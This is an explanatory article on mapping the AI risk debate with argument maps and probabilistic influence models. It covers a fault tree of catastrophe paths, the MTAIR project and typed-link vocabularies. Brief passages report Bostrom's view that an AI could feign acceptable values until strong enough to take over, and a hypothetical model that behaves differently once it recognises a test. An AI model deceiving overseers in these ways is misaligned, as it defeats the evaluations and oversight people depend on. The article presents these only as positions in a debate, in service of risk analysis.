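# Argument maps of the AI risk debate with typed links between claims

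## Argument maps, influence links and typed links

An argument map is a diagram or database that breaks a debate into separate claims and shows how they relate to one another. Each claim, and often each source, is a node, usually drawn as a box. Each relation between nodes is a link, usually drawn as a line or an arrow. Teachers use argument maps to train critical thinking. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI adopted them because their debate is spread across hundreds of papers, essays and forum threads.

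The AI risk debate concerns whether AI systems could cause a catastrophe (up to human extinction), how soon this could happen, and what would prevent it. A single question, such as whether AI systems will soon speed up AI research, draws on economics, hardware statistics and analogies with the brain. An argument map should let readers look up what objections a claim has met, or which other claims would be undermined if a certain study turned out to be wrong, which otherwise requires reading much of the literature.

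In *Concept mapping, mind mapping and argument mapping*, Davies (2010) distinguishes argument maps from two older techniques, mind maps and concept maps, largely by what their lines mean. In a mind map, which goes back to Tony Buzan in the 1970s, a line stands for any association between two ideas. In a concept map, which grew out of Joseph Novak's work on how children come to understand science, the line carries a phrase such as "leads to" or "is part of". In an argument map, the line is an inference between whole statements, marked "because" or "but". Davies thinks a concept map is ill suited to the case for an earlier US intervention in a currency crisis, because that is a position to defend rather than a relation between concepts. An argument map leaves out looser relations such as cause and effect. Most maps of AI risk don't fit neatly into any of these types, because they put claims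 in the boxes, as argument maps do, but their arrows mean only that one claim bears on the probability of another.

### The basic vocabulary

A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "AI systems will become extremely powerful". A variable is a quantity, or a question with several possible answers, such as "how much computing power a lab spends on experiments". Both can be nodes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a study of AI systems that improve their successors, contains a diagram of variables, including data and two uses of computing power ("compute"). People can't accept or reject a variable, but they can dispute a claim about its value, such as "labs will run short of compute for experiments".

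Premises are claims that someone offers as reasons for a further claim, the conclusion. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) bases its analysis of extinction risk on an argument with two premises. The first is that AI systems will keep improving until they are extremely powerful, and the second is that if they become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. The conclusion is that AI systems will destroy humanity. Neither premise is enough to establish this alone, so a careful map joins both to the conclusion with one link instead of giving each its own. A reader who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of the premises, and can look for the objections to that one.

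A conditional probability is the probability of one claim on the supposition that another is true, for example the probability that AI systems destroy humanity, given that they become extremely powerful. The second premise of *AI Survival Stories* amounts to setting this probability at 1. Someone who finds that too strong can put in a lower number and multiply:

P(powerful and destructive) = P(powerful) × P(destructive, given powerful)

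With invented figures of 0.8 and 0.1, the result is 0.08. The argument is now a small forecast, and the question is how probable the second premise is rather than whether it is true.

### One pair of claims, two kinds of link

An influence link between two nodes means only that information about one changes the probability of the other. A map whose links are all of this kind is an influence model, and it is usually meant to include probabilities. A typed link is labeled with the relation between the nodes, such as "supports" or "relies on", and a map made of these links is a typed argument map.

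The dispute is about a "software-only intelligence explosion". In this scenario AI systems do AI research, their discoveries make better AI systems, those do better research, and progress runs away without any new hardware. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examine the best-known objection. Research needs compute for experiments as well as cognitive labour, which is to say thinking. If the two are what economists call gross complements, extra thinking is of little use without extra compute, and a huge population of automated researchers ends up waiting for machines. If they are gross substitutes, the researchers can get round the shortage, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully. The two claims to be linked are these:

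- Complements claim: in AI research, compute and cognitive labour are gross complements.
- Bottleneck claim: a shortage of compute will prevent a software-only intelligence explosion.

In an influence model, an arrow runs from the complements claim to the bottleneck claim, and the modeller attaches two conditional probabilities to it. For example, the bottleneck claim might have a probability of 0.8 if the complements claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. A modeller who gives the complements claim even odds then gets 0.5 for the bottleneck claim. If a new study raises the probability of the complements claim to 0.9, the probability of the bottleneck claim rises to 0.74. This calculation is useful, but the arrow doesn't show whether the complements claim is a premise of the bottleneck claim, a symptom of it or evidence against it.

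In a typed argument map, the link runs the other way, from the bottleneck claim to the complements claim it relies on. Whitfill and Wu similarly write that the objection "crucially relies on" complementarity. The "relies on" label means that if the complements claim fails, the bottleneck claim loses its present justification but could still be true. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists a shortage of compute for training, as distinct from experiments, as another possible constraint on progress, so someone could rebuild the bottleneck claim on that. The typed link has no number attached, so it shows which claim the objection relies on but not how likely the objection is to be right.

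Spelling out the relation also brings a second dependence to light. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the rate at which algorithms improve is

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, θ is a scaling constant, and F is the research effort that compute K and labour L yield together. The exponent φ captures whether improvements get easier to find as algorithms get better (above 1) or harder (below 1), and λ, at most 1, allows for waste when many researchers work in parallel. If K is fixed and the inputs are complements, F has a ceiling however large L grows, and growth explodes only if φ is above 1. If the inputs are substitutes, growth explodes if φ + λ exceeds 1. So the objection relies on both complementarity and the premise that φ is at most 1. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 fairly implausible, since it would allow an explosion even with a constant number of human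 researchers, but the objection still depends on ruling it out. A typed map can record this premise with a second "relies on" link, while an influence model with only the two original nodes hides it in the 0.8.

The evidence on whether compute and labour are complements shows why a typed argument map needs more labels. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much the mix of compute and labour shifts when their relative price changes. The inputs are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58 in a model with raw compute as the input, which makes the two substitutes. A second model instead used the number of experiments near the scale of the largest current models that the compute could run. It gave −0.10, which is statistically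 indistinguishable from zero and so points to strong complements. The map gives the study a "reports finding" link to each claim and joins the claims with "inconsistent with", meaning that they cannot both be true. The stronger label "contradicts" would be wrong because it also requires one of them to be true, and both are false if the elasticity is exactly 1.

An influence model would more likely have a single node for the elasticity, with its probability spread over high and low values. That represents the uncertainty well enough but hides the fact that both ends of the range come from one small study. A typed map can also mislead if the map-maker shortens the claims to "substitutes" and "complements". The second estimate is about experiments and labour, not compute and labour, and the two results conflict over which model correctly describes a lab's research. The shortened claims leave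 this out.

### Where the call for typed links came from

The idea of using labelled links to map the AI risk debate came from Harrison Durland, who was not an AI researcher. During an internship, he had built a small map of the literature on whether poverty causes terrorism, and he thought the method might suit other complicated questions. He asked about it on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and many of whom worry about AI. The forum's *Epistemology* page dates his question 30 August 2021. He asked whether such an "epistemic map" already existed, whether it was feasible, and whether it would help with disputes such as how fast AI progress will be. He said he was doubtful, because if the idea were good, someone would probably have built one already.

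Months later Durland added a list of the features he had in mind:

1. The structure is free. Many mind-mapping programs force every node to hang from a central topic, and he wanted none of that.
2. The links carry labels that describe the relation, in place of a generic line for "related".
3. Studies, datasets, observations and people can be nodes, as well as claims.
4. The map can apply if-then rules. If three claims depend on an assumption and a study finds the assumption false, the software flags the three claims for review, then flags whatever depends on them.
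5. Studies, datasets and people have shared identifiers, so that two researchers who both use the Global Terrorism Database can merge their maps without ending up with two copies of it.
6. A link can join more than two nodes. Durland marked this one as a preference, having never seen software do it smoothly.

He knew of several programs that handled the first three reasonably well, but none that handled all of the first four. The fourth came from an earlier project, in which he found an experiment on prediction markets whose design seemed flawed to him and whose result was surprising. He estimated that between 50 and 100 later studies cited it, and some of them copied its design.

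The compute dispute is a similar case. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every lab in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They warn that if the ratio has changed a lot over time, both of their estimates could be wrong, the second one badly. In Durland's kind of map, both estimates would rely on the one-third ratio, and better accounts from a single lab could flag both. The flag would then pass to later work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that compute for experiments will hold back AI progress, but its own model leaves out such bottlenecks. The flag therefore belongs on that remark, not on the paper's results. A map with only a "cites" link between the two papers could not show that difference.

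Two members of the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) replied to Durland. The project was turning an earlier diagram of AI risk hypotheses into a model with probabilities. One of the two, Aryeh Englander, asked whether MTAIR was close to what Durland was looking for and what software Durland had used (*All of Aryeh Englander's Comments + Replies*). Durland answered that MTAIR was among the closest things he had seen, but that its links seemed to be mostly "X influences Y". He wanted links for "these two claims are inconsistent", "this study found that" and "this claim supports that one".

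David Manheim replied that he liked the idea of richer links, but that parts of the debate are closer to prediction than to argument. Using a chain of arguments about brains and computing power as an example, he said the project wanted to know both how strong each argument was and what it implied about when advanced AI would arrive, which requires a map with quantities. Unlike Semantica Pro, the program Durland had used, MTAIR's program Analytica could express that an argument implies 50% faster progress, with a margin of error, and then simulate the outcome. Manheim conceded that Analytica did not really represent conflicting models. He said the project was not committed to it, but had to pick something or spend all its time on preliminaries. He suggested representing different parts of the debate in different ways, and raised the possibility of working together.

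Durland accepted the criticism and added that his version of Semantica Pro had no if-then logic either, so his own map lacked the flagging he cared about most. Each man had identified a real gap in the other's program and admitted one in his own, but neither argued that a map cannot have both labels and numbers. Durland came to see the difference as a question of which to do first. In *Research + Reality Graphing to Support AI Policy (and more)*, his account of a later AI policy graph that he had stopped working on, he wrote that he would begin by sharing ideas to save people reading time, and leave room to add estimates afterwards. He worried that a project that started by asking for probabilities would struggle to attract contributors.

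Anyone who builds a map of this debate first has to decide whether its questions need influence links, typed links or both, then choose the kinds of node and link, and then extract the claims and links from the texts. The next step is to work out which claims stand and which need review, and to add probabilities where someone needs a forecast, or evidence where someone needs to know that a system is safe. The last tasks are to keep the map up to date as several people contribute to it and to test whether it helps its readers.

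## Deciding whether the debate needs influence links or typed links

Researchers had built several influence models of AI risk before Durland asked for typed links. The successes and limits of those models are the best available evidence on when influence links are enough.

### A fault tree of the paths to catastrophe

Engineers use fault trees to work out how a disaster could happen. The disaster goes at the top, the events that could cause it go below, and a gate joins each event to its causes. An AND gate means all the causes must occur, and an OR gate means one is enough. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects.

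In Barrett and Baum's tree, a catastrophe requires six conditions: a superintelligence is possible, someone builds a "seed AI" that can improve itself, attempts to contain it fail, humans fail to give it safe goals, it doesn't arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones. Lower down, OR gates list alternatives, such as designing the seed AI from scratch or copying a human brain in software. Barrett and Baum also drew boxes for decisions, such as setting up boards to review risky research, with arrows to the events those decisions would affect.

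A gate holds more information than a plain influence link because it shows how causes combine, which is sometimes in dispute. Barrett and Baum did not know whether safe goals require precautions both before launch and during self-improvement, or whether precautions at either stage would be enough. They labelled the gate "AND/OR?" and suggested that a modeller could give each version a probability. They put no probabilities in the tree because rigorous estimates would have taken much more research.

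A year later, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, put numbers on the upper part of the tree to represent a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Bostrom thinks an AI could pretend to have acceptable values until it was strong enough to take over. Goertzel thinks it would give itself away first, because a web of lies is hard to keep up for an AI that is still less clever than the people watching it. The two also disagree about how hard it is to give an AI human values, and about whether an AI would come to hold such values without help. Baum and colleagues turned each disagreement into a pair of probabilities:

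| Condition | On Bostrom's view | On Goertzel's view | Weight on Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Humans fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| The AI does not give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

They set the probabilities of the other three conditions to 1 and multiplied, which gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.51 on Bostrom's views and 0.1 on Goertzel's. They then took a weighted average of the two views on each condition, with weights that reflect their own opinion of the arguments, and got 0.25.

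Baum and colleagues estimated these figures from Bostrom's and Goertzel's writings. They warned that many could be badly wrong, and thought readers would learn more from the analysis than from the results. Whatever the exact figures, cutting an AI off from the world makes it easier to contain but may also stop it from learning human values, so the same measure lowers one probability in the table and raises another. An influence model is good at exposing this kind of trade-off but much worse at preserving arguments. The model reduces the argument about lies to a gap of 0.1 between two probabilities and a weight of 0.9 on Goertzel's side, so anyone who found a flaw in that argument would have to go back to the paper to learn which numbers to change.

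### From a drawing to a model that computes

Cottier and Shah (2019) drew the diagram in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* to help researchers find where they disagree, not to calculate anything. Its boxes include disputed questions, such as whether the first AI with general human-level abilities will behave like a single agent pursuing goals. Arrows lead from these to other questions, failure scenarios and research approaches. Some arrows are labelled "yes", "no" or "defer", with a reason. In general, though, Cottier and Shah describe the arrows as "flows of evidence or soft relations" and warn readers not to take them as logical implications.

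The comments below the diagram show how quickly people can forget why they drew an arrow. One reader asked why an arrow ran from agent-like AI to a scenario in which AI outcompetes humans economically. One of the two authors replied that he couldn't be certain, since a few months had passed and he hadn't written down the reason in detail. He then worked out a plausible one: AI systems that compete with humans are to some extent working against them, and having goals of their own makes this worse.

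In October 2021 another reader started to rebuild the diagram in a program for belief networks, intending to add numbers, and noticed several gaps. For example, no arrow connected the question of whether current machine learning scales up to general AI with the scenario of many powerful AIs. The reader suspected that Google Drawings, which the authors had used, had made such gaps hard to spot. The authors had also left out some weaker connections to avoid clutter. The reader asked whether anyone still used the diagram. By then Cottier was part of the MTAIR team, which was building the diagram's successor.

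The MTAIR team wanted a model that could compute forecasts, so it chose Analytica, a commercial program for decision models. Its diagrams contain variable nodes, which hold hypotheses or quantities, and modules, which open into further diagrams on topics such as hardware progress. Small square nodes stand for AND, OR and NOT. The arrows are influence links, which need not represent causes. No chain of arrows may lead back to where it started, which keeps the calculation manageable but rules out feedback. The team acknowledged this limitation, since early AI systems might speed up economic growth, which would pay for more computing power and so for better AI.

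The plan was to collect estimates from experts and run the model many times with values drawn at random from those estimates (Monte Carlo simulation). This would give the probability that advanced AI arrives by a given date, that a given catastrophe happens, or that a given line of safety research prevents it. The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), presents the model's structure and an "initial software-based implementation" that accepts probabilities.

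Getting those probabilities proved harder than drawing the structure. Experts disagree about what some of the terms mean, including "mesa-optimiser", roughly an AI system that develops a goal of its own during training. If two experts understand the word differently, their estimates of how likely mesa-optimisers are to emerge can't be compared. The team therefore designed an exercise in which experts sort cards labelled with such terms into groups and explain their choices. The team had tried the exercise only internally when it described the method.

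The team did build a demonstration in Analytica that includes the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, according to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a thesis on an automated successor to MTAIR. But much of the recent work on influence models addresses narrower questions than the whole AI risk debate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and on some ways of losing control of AI. One method it describes splits a cyberattack into steps and has experts estimate how an AI system's score on a hacking benchmark affects the chance of success at each step. At least some data exist on these questions.

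The 22 experts at the workshop behind the paper reached no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which risk. One candidate is the Bayesian network, an influence model in which every node has a table of conditional probabilities. It can't represent feedback without extensions, and its tables can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no inputs needs 8 probabilities, and one with ten inputs needs 1,024. Correlations are another problem, since a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models assume none are.

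### The brain-and-compute argument as variables

Manheim's example about brains and computing power is short enough to draw both ways. In the thread under Durland's *Intro: Epistemic Maps* (2021), he set out six arguments:

- **1:** Comparisons with the brain suggest that there is already enough compute to run an AI.
- **2 (against 1):** Training an AI is more like evolving a brain than like running one.
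- **2a:** The compute needed for that is 30 years away.
- **2b (against 2a):** Optimising directly for the goal will be more efficient than evolution.
- **2c (against 2b):** Nobody knows exactly what the goal is.
- **2d (for 2b):** Researchers still manage to do things like computer vision.

To draw this as an influence model, the modeller first picks an outcome to forecast, such as whether there will be enough compute to train an advanced AI by 2031, ten years after the exchange. The outcome depends on whether training resembles running a brain or evolving one, and on whether direct optimisation needs much less compute than evolution. Suppose the modeller assigns a probability of 0.3 to "running" and 0.7 to "evolving", assigns 0.6 to direct optimisation needing much less compute, and treats the two variables as independent. All the figures here are invented.

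| Training resembles | Direct optimisation much cheaper? | Probability of this case | Probability of enough compute by 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a brain | Makes no difference | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Evolving a brain | Yes | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Evolving a brain | No | 0.28 | 0.05 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives the forecast:

0.30 × 0.95 + 0.42 × 0.50 + 0.28 × 0.05 ≈ 0.51

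The odds are about even, so 2031 is also roughly the model's median date. In the table, the forecast would rise to 0.95 if researchers established that training resembles running a brain, and fall to 0.32 if it resembles evolving one. Settling whether direct optimisation takes little compute would move the forecast only to 0.64 or 0.32. On these figures, a funder who could pay for one study should choose the comparison with the brain, provided that the two questions are equally easy to answer.

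Arguments 2c and 2d do not appear in the table. They are reasons for making the 0.6 lower or higher, and a reader who sees only the 0.6 can't tell that anyone raised them. The modeller could add another variable for whether a vague goal gets in the way of direct optimisation, but the reader would still see a number, not the argument about computer vision. MTAIR did something similar on a larger scale when it turned argument 2b into a divisor. One of its estimates started from the compute evolution would have needed to produce human intelligence, and divided this by a factor for how much faster human engineers might get there.

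### The same argument as claims with typed links

A typed argument map requires a decision about what each objection is aimed at, and here that causes trouble immediately. Manheim marked argument 2 as "contra 1", but both can be true. Today's computers might be powerful enough to run an AI even if finding the right program through training takes vastly more compute. Argument 2 is really an objection to a step that nobody wrote down, from having enough compute to run an AI to having enough to build one. The map therefore needs two more claims:

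- **C, the conclusion:** There is already enough compute to build an AI.
- **P, an implicit premise** (one that the argument needs and its author does not state): Building an AI takes little more compute than running one.

With these in place, the links are as follows:

| From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|
| C | relies on | 1 and P together |
| 2 | inconsistent with | P |
| 2a | relies on | 2 |
| 2b | attacks | the step from 2 to 2a |
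| 2c | attacks | 2b |
| 2d | supports | 2b |

The map shows the grounds of each dispute. Someone who puts forward 2b can accept that training resembles evolution and deny only that it must need as many resources. They would then disagree with the 30-year estimate but not with argument 2. If the map also has nodes for sources, a reader can see who holds each view and which claims have no source. The 30-year estimate would be one of those claims, since Manheim gave it only as an illustration and cited nothing for it.

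The links also show what happens when a claim fails. If argument 2 is wrong, the 30-year estimate loses its justification, the map no longer contains an objection to P, and the argument over direct optimisation no longer matters to this dispute. If argument 1 is wrong, C loses its justification regardless of what training resembles. If 2d is wrong, the effect is much smaller, because 2b loses one supporting reason and might have others.

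This version gives no date and doesn't show whether direct optimisation would save half of evolution's compute or nearly all of it, and the forecast depends heavily on which. Drawing it also takes more judgement. Manheim offered computer vision as support for 2b, but it works at least as well as a reply to 2c, because programs learn to recognise cats although nobody can write down exactly what makes something a picture of a cat. One map-maker might draw 2d as support for 2b, another as an attack on 2c, and a third as both. In the influence model, all three would have raised the 0.6.

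### Whether influence models can express inconsistency

Durland's complaint about MTAIR's links might suggest that an influence model cannot mark two claims as inconsistent, but it can. The modeller gives the two claims a joint probability of zero. For claims P and 2, again with invented figures, the table might be:

| | 2 is true | 2 is false |
|---|---|---|
| **P is true** | 0 | 0.3 |
| **P is false** | 0.5 | 0.2 |

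The zero means that P and 2 are never both true. The 0.2 allows both to be false, as they would be if training took about as much compute as a human brain uses between birth and adulthood. (MTAIR's model also included an estimate of this kind.) If the 0.2 were also zero, exactly one of the claims would have to be true, so they would contradict each other. A probability table can therefore distinguish precisely between "inconsistent with" and "contradicts".

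It can also introduce a contradiction that nobody argued for. The earlier influence model allowed training to resemble either running a brain or evolving one, and nothing else. Baum and colleagues made a similar assumption when they required their weights on Bostrom and Goertzel to add up to 1, though they said both men could be wrong.

The zero doesn't show why the modeller entered it. It might follow from the meanings of the words, from a measurement, or from a hunch that the combination is too unlikely to include. The modeller can explain it in a comment, but software can't use ordinary comments to find every zero that depends on a particular study. A mistaken zero is also unusually hard to correct. Updating on new evidence multiplies the old probability by a factor, and zero times anything is zero, so somebody has to notice the mistake and change the table by hand. In a typed argument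 map, the "inconsistent with" link can have its own source and objections.

Disagreement about the structure of a model is harder to handle, a weakness that Manheim conceded in Analytica. One way round it is the "AND/OR?" gate, which gives each structure a probability and averages the results, but the average may be a figure that no party to the dispute would defend. Neither Bostrom's views nor Goertzel's imply the 0.25 that Baum and colleagues calculated, and a reader learns more about the dispute from the separate results of 0.51 and 0.1. A modeller can represent conflicting views without typed links by keeping the rival versions separate. The case for typed links therefore has to be that they keep the reasons for a disagreement in a form that people and software can search.

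### Criteria for choosing

The choice between influence links and typed links depends mainly on what the reader has to decide. A funder comparing two ways of reducing a risk needs an influence model, as does a regulator who wants to know whether the risk exceeds a limit. A newcomer looking for the objections to a claim needs typed links, and so does a researcher who has just learned that a much-cited study was flawed.

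Some conditions make an influence model a bad place to start even when people want numbers:

- **The experts dispute the terms.** MTAIR found that it had to sort out the vocabulary before it could ask for estimates. A typed map can record two definitions and show which claims rely on which.
- **There is very little evidence.** Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that experts who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe are often giving their best guess, and recommends that analysts also use ways of handling uncertainty that don't require a probability.
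- **Each outcome has many inputs.** Somebody has to fill in the tables, and a table with 1,024 entries will mostly contain guesses.

A typed map is the wrong choice when people agree on how something works and differ only about a quantity. If one forecaster thinks available compute doubles every year and another thinks it takes two years, the map can record little more than that the two claims are inconsistent. An influence model shows how far apart this puts their forecast dates. Typed maps and influence models both have trouble with feedback. A typed map can describe a loop in which AI speeds up AI research, but calculating how fast the loop runs requires a model that simulates change over time. A small dispute may not need a map, as with Manheim's six arguments, which were readable as a list in a forum comment.

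Using both kinds of link makes sense when a forecast has disputed inputs and people will keep revising it. The brain-and-compute example supports the order Durland preferred in *Research + Reality Graphing to Support AI Policy (and more)*, with ideas first and estimates later. The typed version revealed that argument 2 targets an unstated premise, which is useful to know before choosing the variables. The map-maker can then pick the few claims that the forecast depends on, make them variables, and add a "relies on" link from each probability to the claims behind it. The 0.6 would rely on 2b, which 2d supports. If someone showed that computer vision is a poor guide to other tasks, the software could flag the 0.6 and then the forecast of 0.51, and a person would decide whether to change them.

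This is close to Manheim's suggestion of representing different parts of the debate in different ways. The drawback is that the two halves have to be kept consistent. Whenever someone rewords or splits a claim, someone else has to check the probabilities that rely on it. Modellers who use only numbers have a similar problem, and Jackson and colleagues still list keeping track of a risk model's assumptions as one of the field's open questions.

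## Choosing the kinds of node and link

The typed map of Manheim's six arguments needed four labels and one link that ran from argument 2b to the step between two other claims. A program whose arrows can only join boxes cannot draw that link. Designers of argument software have dealt with such problems for decades and have published several vocabularies, or lists of permitted nodes and links. A map-maker can adopt one of them or borrow from several.

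### Vocabularies for debates and arguments

One of the simplest schemes is the issue-based information system (IBIS), which Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed in 1970 for planning problems. An issue is a question, a position is an answer to it, and an argument supports or objects to a position. Jeff Conklin and Michael Begeman turned IBIS into a graphical program, gIBIS, in the 1980s. Suppose the issue is whether governments should license the training of large AI models. "Yes" is one position, "no, but they should require audits" is another, and "licences would protect the biggest companies" is an argument against the first. People can use IBIS in a meeting with very little training. But each argument is a single node, so a critic can't reject one premise and accept the rest. IBIS also has no link to show whether two positions could both be right.

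The philosopher Stephen Toulmin split an argument into six parts by function. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with a city's debate about bike lanes. The last column applies them to an invented argument about an AI model.

| Role | What it does | Bike lanes | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | States what is at issue | The city should add protected bike lanes. | The model will behave well after release. |
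| Grounds | Give evidence for the claim | Streets with protected lanes have fewer cyclist injuries. | It behaved well in tests. |
| Warrant | Makes the evidence relevant | Safer infrastructure reduces the risk of crashes. | Models that behave well in tests behave well in use. |
| Backing | Supports the warrant | Safety studies and design guidelines | Earlier models did as well in use as in tests. |
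| Qualifier | Limits the claim | Especially on busy urban corridors | On tasks like those in the tests |
| Rebuttal | Gives a condition under which the claim may fail | Not where losing a traffic lane would hold up emergency vehicles | Not if the model can recognise a test |

Authors often leave out the warrant, so giving it a separate role prompts the map-maker to look for implicit premises like the one missing from Manheim's list. But Toulmin's scheme requires a whole argument. In *Nanoarguments*, Balseiro considered a version of the scheme called the Argument Model Ontology when designing a vocabulary for online scholarly debate. In that version, anyone who labels a statement a "claim" is committed to an argument with evidence and a warrant. Many statements in a debate have no argument attached yet, so Balseiro made Toulmin's roles optional.

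The Argument Interchange Format (AIF) has a more basic vocabulary, because its purpose is to let different argument programs exchange data. *The Argument Interchange Format (AIF) Specification* (2011), from the Argumentation Research Group, University of Dundee, defines one kind of node for statements and another for the relations between them. A relation node can be an inference, a conflict or a preference. Two statements may never be joined directly. An inference node must have at least one premise and exactly one conclusion.

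In the specification's example, "Dr. Phil says that tipping lowers self-esteem" and "Dr. Phil is an expert in psychology" lead to an inference node, which leads to "Tipping lowers self-esteem". The objection "Dr. Phil is not reliable" leads to a conflict node, which points at the inference node. Dr. Phil may well have made the claim, and it may well be true, but his saying so is no longer a good reason to believe it. Manheim's argument 2b needed this kind of link.

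The Centre for Argument Technology's *IAT guidelines and tutorials* (2023) have analysts mark inference, conflict and rephrase, which links two versions of the same point. A map of the AI risk debate needs some way to link such versions, since one writer's "short timelines" may or may not mean the same as another's "transformative AI within ten years".

Argdown, a language for writing argument maps as plain text, treats two sentences with the same title as one claim, so an author can rephrase a claim without creating a new one. According to Argdown's *The Syntax*, an author can write an argument as a numbered list of premises, a line of hyphens and a conclusion, then attach objections to any premise or to the line of hyphens.

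Argdown has two modes. In the default "loose" mode, a plus sign between two statements means one supports the other, and a minus sign means one attacks the other. In "strict" mode, the plus sign means one statement entails the other, so the first can't be true without the second. The minus sign means they are inconsistent, and a third symbol means they contradict each other. Changing the mode therefore changes what the author has asserted. This change is hard to see in the drawing, because Argdown's *Elements of an argument map* assigns green arrows to both support and entailment. The software also doesn't check for consistency, so an author can write that one claim both entails another and is inconsistent with it.

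### Vocabularies for research papers

*Modelling Naturalistic Argumentation in Research Literatures* (Buckingham Shum, Uren and colleagues, 2004) describes ScholOnto, a vocabulary meant to let researchers with no training in logic link claims across papers. It has 36 link labels, such as "is evidence for", "refutes", "solves", "is prerequisite for" and "is analogous to", grouped into six classes. The classes are based on arguments from a wide range of fields, including genetics and film theory. In one example, a paper finds that a new text classifier improves on two older methods, and the link "is inconsistent with" connects this finding to another paper's finding that one of those older methods beats other classifiers. Durland asked for exactly this kind of link in 2021.

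ScholOnto makes node labels optional and stores them with the link, because researchers disagree about how to classify things, and one may see a theory where another sees a problem. In AI, for example, one researcher may cite a scaling law (a curve relating a model's performance to its training compute) as data, while another may treat it as a theory to test. Uren, Buckingham Shum and colleagues add in *Scholarly Publishing and Argument in Hyperspace* that research topics change, while the moves in a debate, such as supporting or challenging a theory, stay much the same.

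Each label also has a hidden direction, positive or negative, and a weight of 1 or 2. "Refutes" is −2, and "is inconsistent with" is −1. The system therefore tolerates mistakes, since a user who picks "agrees with" when "is consistent with" would be more accurate has still made a positive link of weight 1, which a search for positive links will find. However, the catch-all label "other link" is also positive, so a search by direction would count an objection filed under it as agreement.

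A discourse graph has fewer labels and more kinds of node. *Steps Towards an Infrastructure for Scholarly Synthesis* (Chan, Akamatsu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for a family of models that link claims to their supporting evidence and its context, such as the method and the setting. Its example is a researcher studying how to reduce online harassment. One study found that viewers of a Twitch chat behaved less badly after a moderator banned somebody. Another found that restricting access to hateful forums on Reddit did not reduce hate speech among their users. Both findings can be true, since the platforms and the penalties differ, but a map that shortened them to "bans work" and "bans don't work" would show a conflict. Evidence nodes keep what a study observed separate from the general claim people draw from it.

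OASIS Lab's *The Base Grammar* lists the nodes and links that come with one discourse graph program. The nodes are questions, claims, evidence and sources. Evidence can inform a question, and it can support or oppose a claim. These links are enough for a literature review, but none of them connects two claims, so a map of AI risk would need more link types. A related plugin for the note-taking program Obsidian lets users define their own, according to Obsidian Stats' *Discourse Graph*.

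### GroundWork's rules for people and language models

GroundWork is a program in which a person and a large language model build arguments from a set of documents. Vink and colleagues turned Toulmin's six roles into node types and added a seventh, the theme, which is a named group of nodes. They also specified which nodes each link may join. The graph has a fixed layer of material extracted from the documents and a working layer that the user edits.

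| Link | What it may join | Layer | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| grounds for | grounds → claim | both | evidence for a claim |
| warrants | warrant → claim | both | rule behind the step from grounds to claim |
| backs | backing → warrant | both | support for the rule |
| qualifies | qualifier → claim | both | scope or strength of the claim |
| rebuts | rebuttal → claim, grounds or warrant | both | challenge |
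| corroborates | any permitted pair | both | the two agree or reinforce each other |
| replicates | claim → claim | fixed | both report the same finding |
| refines | claim → claim | fixed | one narrows or extends the other |
| contends | claim → claim | fixed | the two are in tension |
| similar | claim → claim, warrant → warrant | fixed | shared meaning or pattern of reasoning |
| draws on | any permitted pair | working | one relies on the other |
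| undermines | any permitted pair | working | one weakens the other |
| member of | node → theme | working | membership of a group |
| grounds for | theme → claim | working | grouped evidence for a claim |
| supports | node → claim | working | counts for the claim in a comparison |
| attacks | node → claim | working | counts against the claim in a comparison |

The fixed endpoints rule out some mistakes, such as backing that points directly at a claim. But warrants point at the claim, not at the step from grounds to claim that they are meant to justify. If a claim has two sets of grounds and two warrants, the links alone don't show which warrant belongs to which grounds. "Contends" is too vague for a reader who needs to know whether two claims can both be true.

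Nobody can edit the fixed layer during an analysis, so several people can work from the same extracted material and compare their results. Anyone who spots an extraction error marks it in the working layer. Each node also includes its source and a judgment such as "confirmed", "questioned" or "rejected".

A language model can't change the working layer by itself. If the user asks for a missing warrant, the model's suggestion goes into a store of proposals and joins the argument only when a person accepts it with the PROMOTE operation. People perform 12 of the 13 operations that Vink and colleagues define, and the model performs only the one that records a result. But a language model also extracts the fixed layer, and no person has to approve what it extracts. When a user compares rival claims, the model also classifies items as for or against each claim, and its classification stands unless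 the user overrides it.

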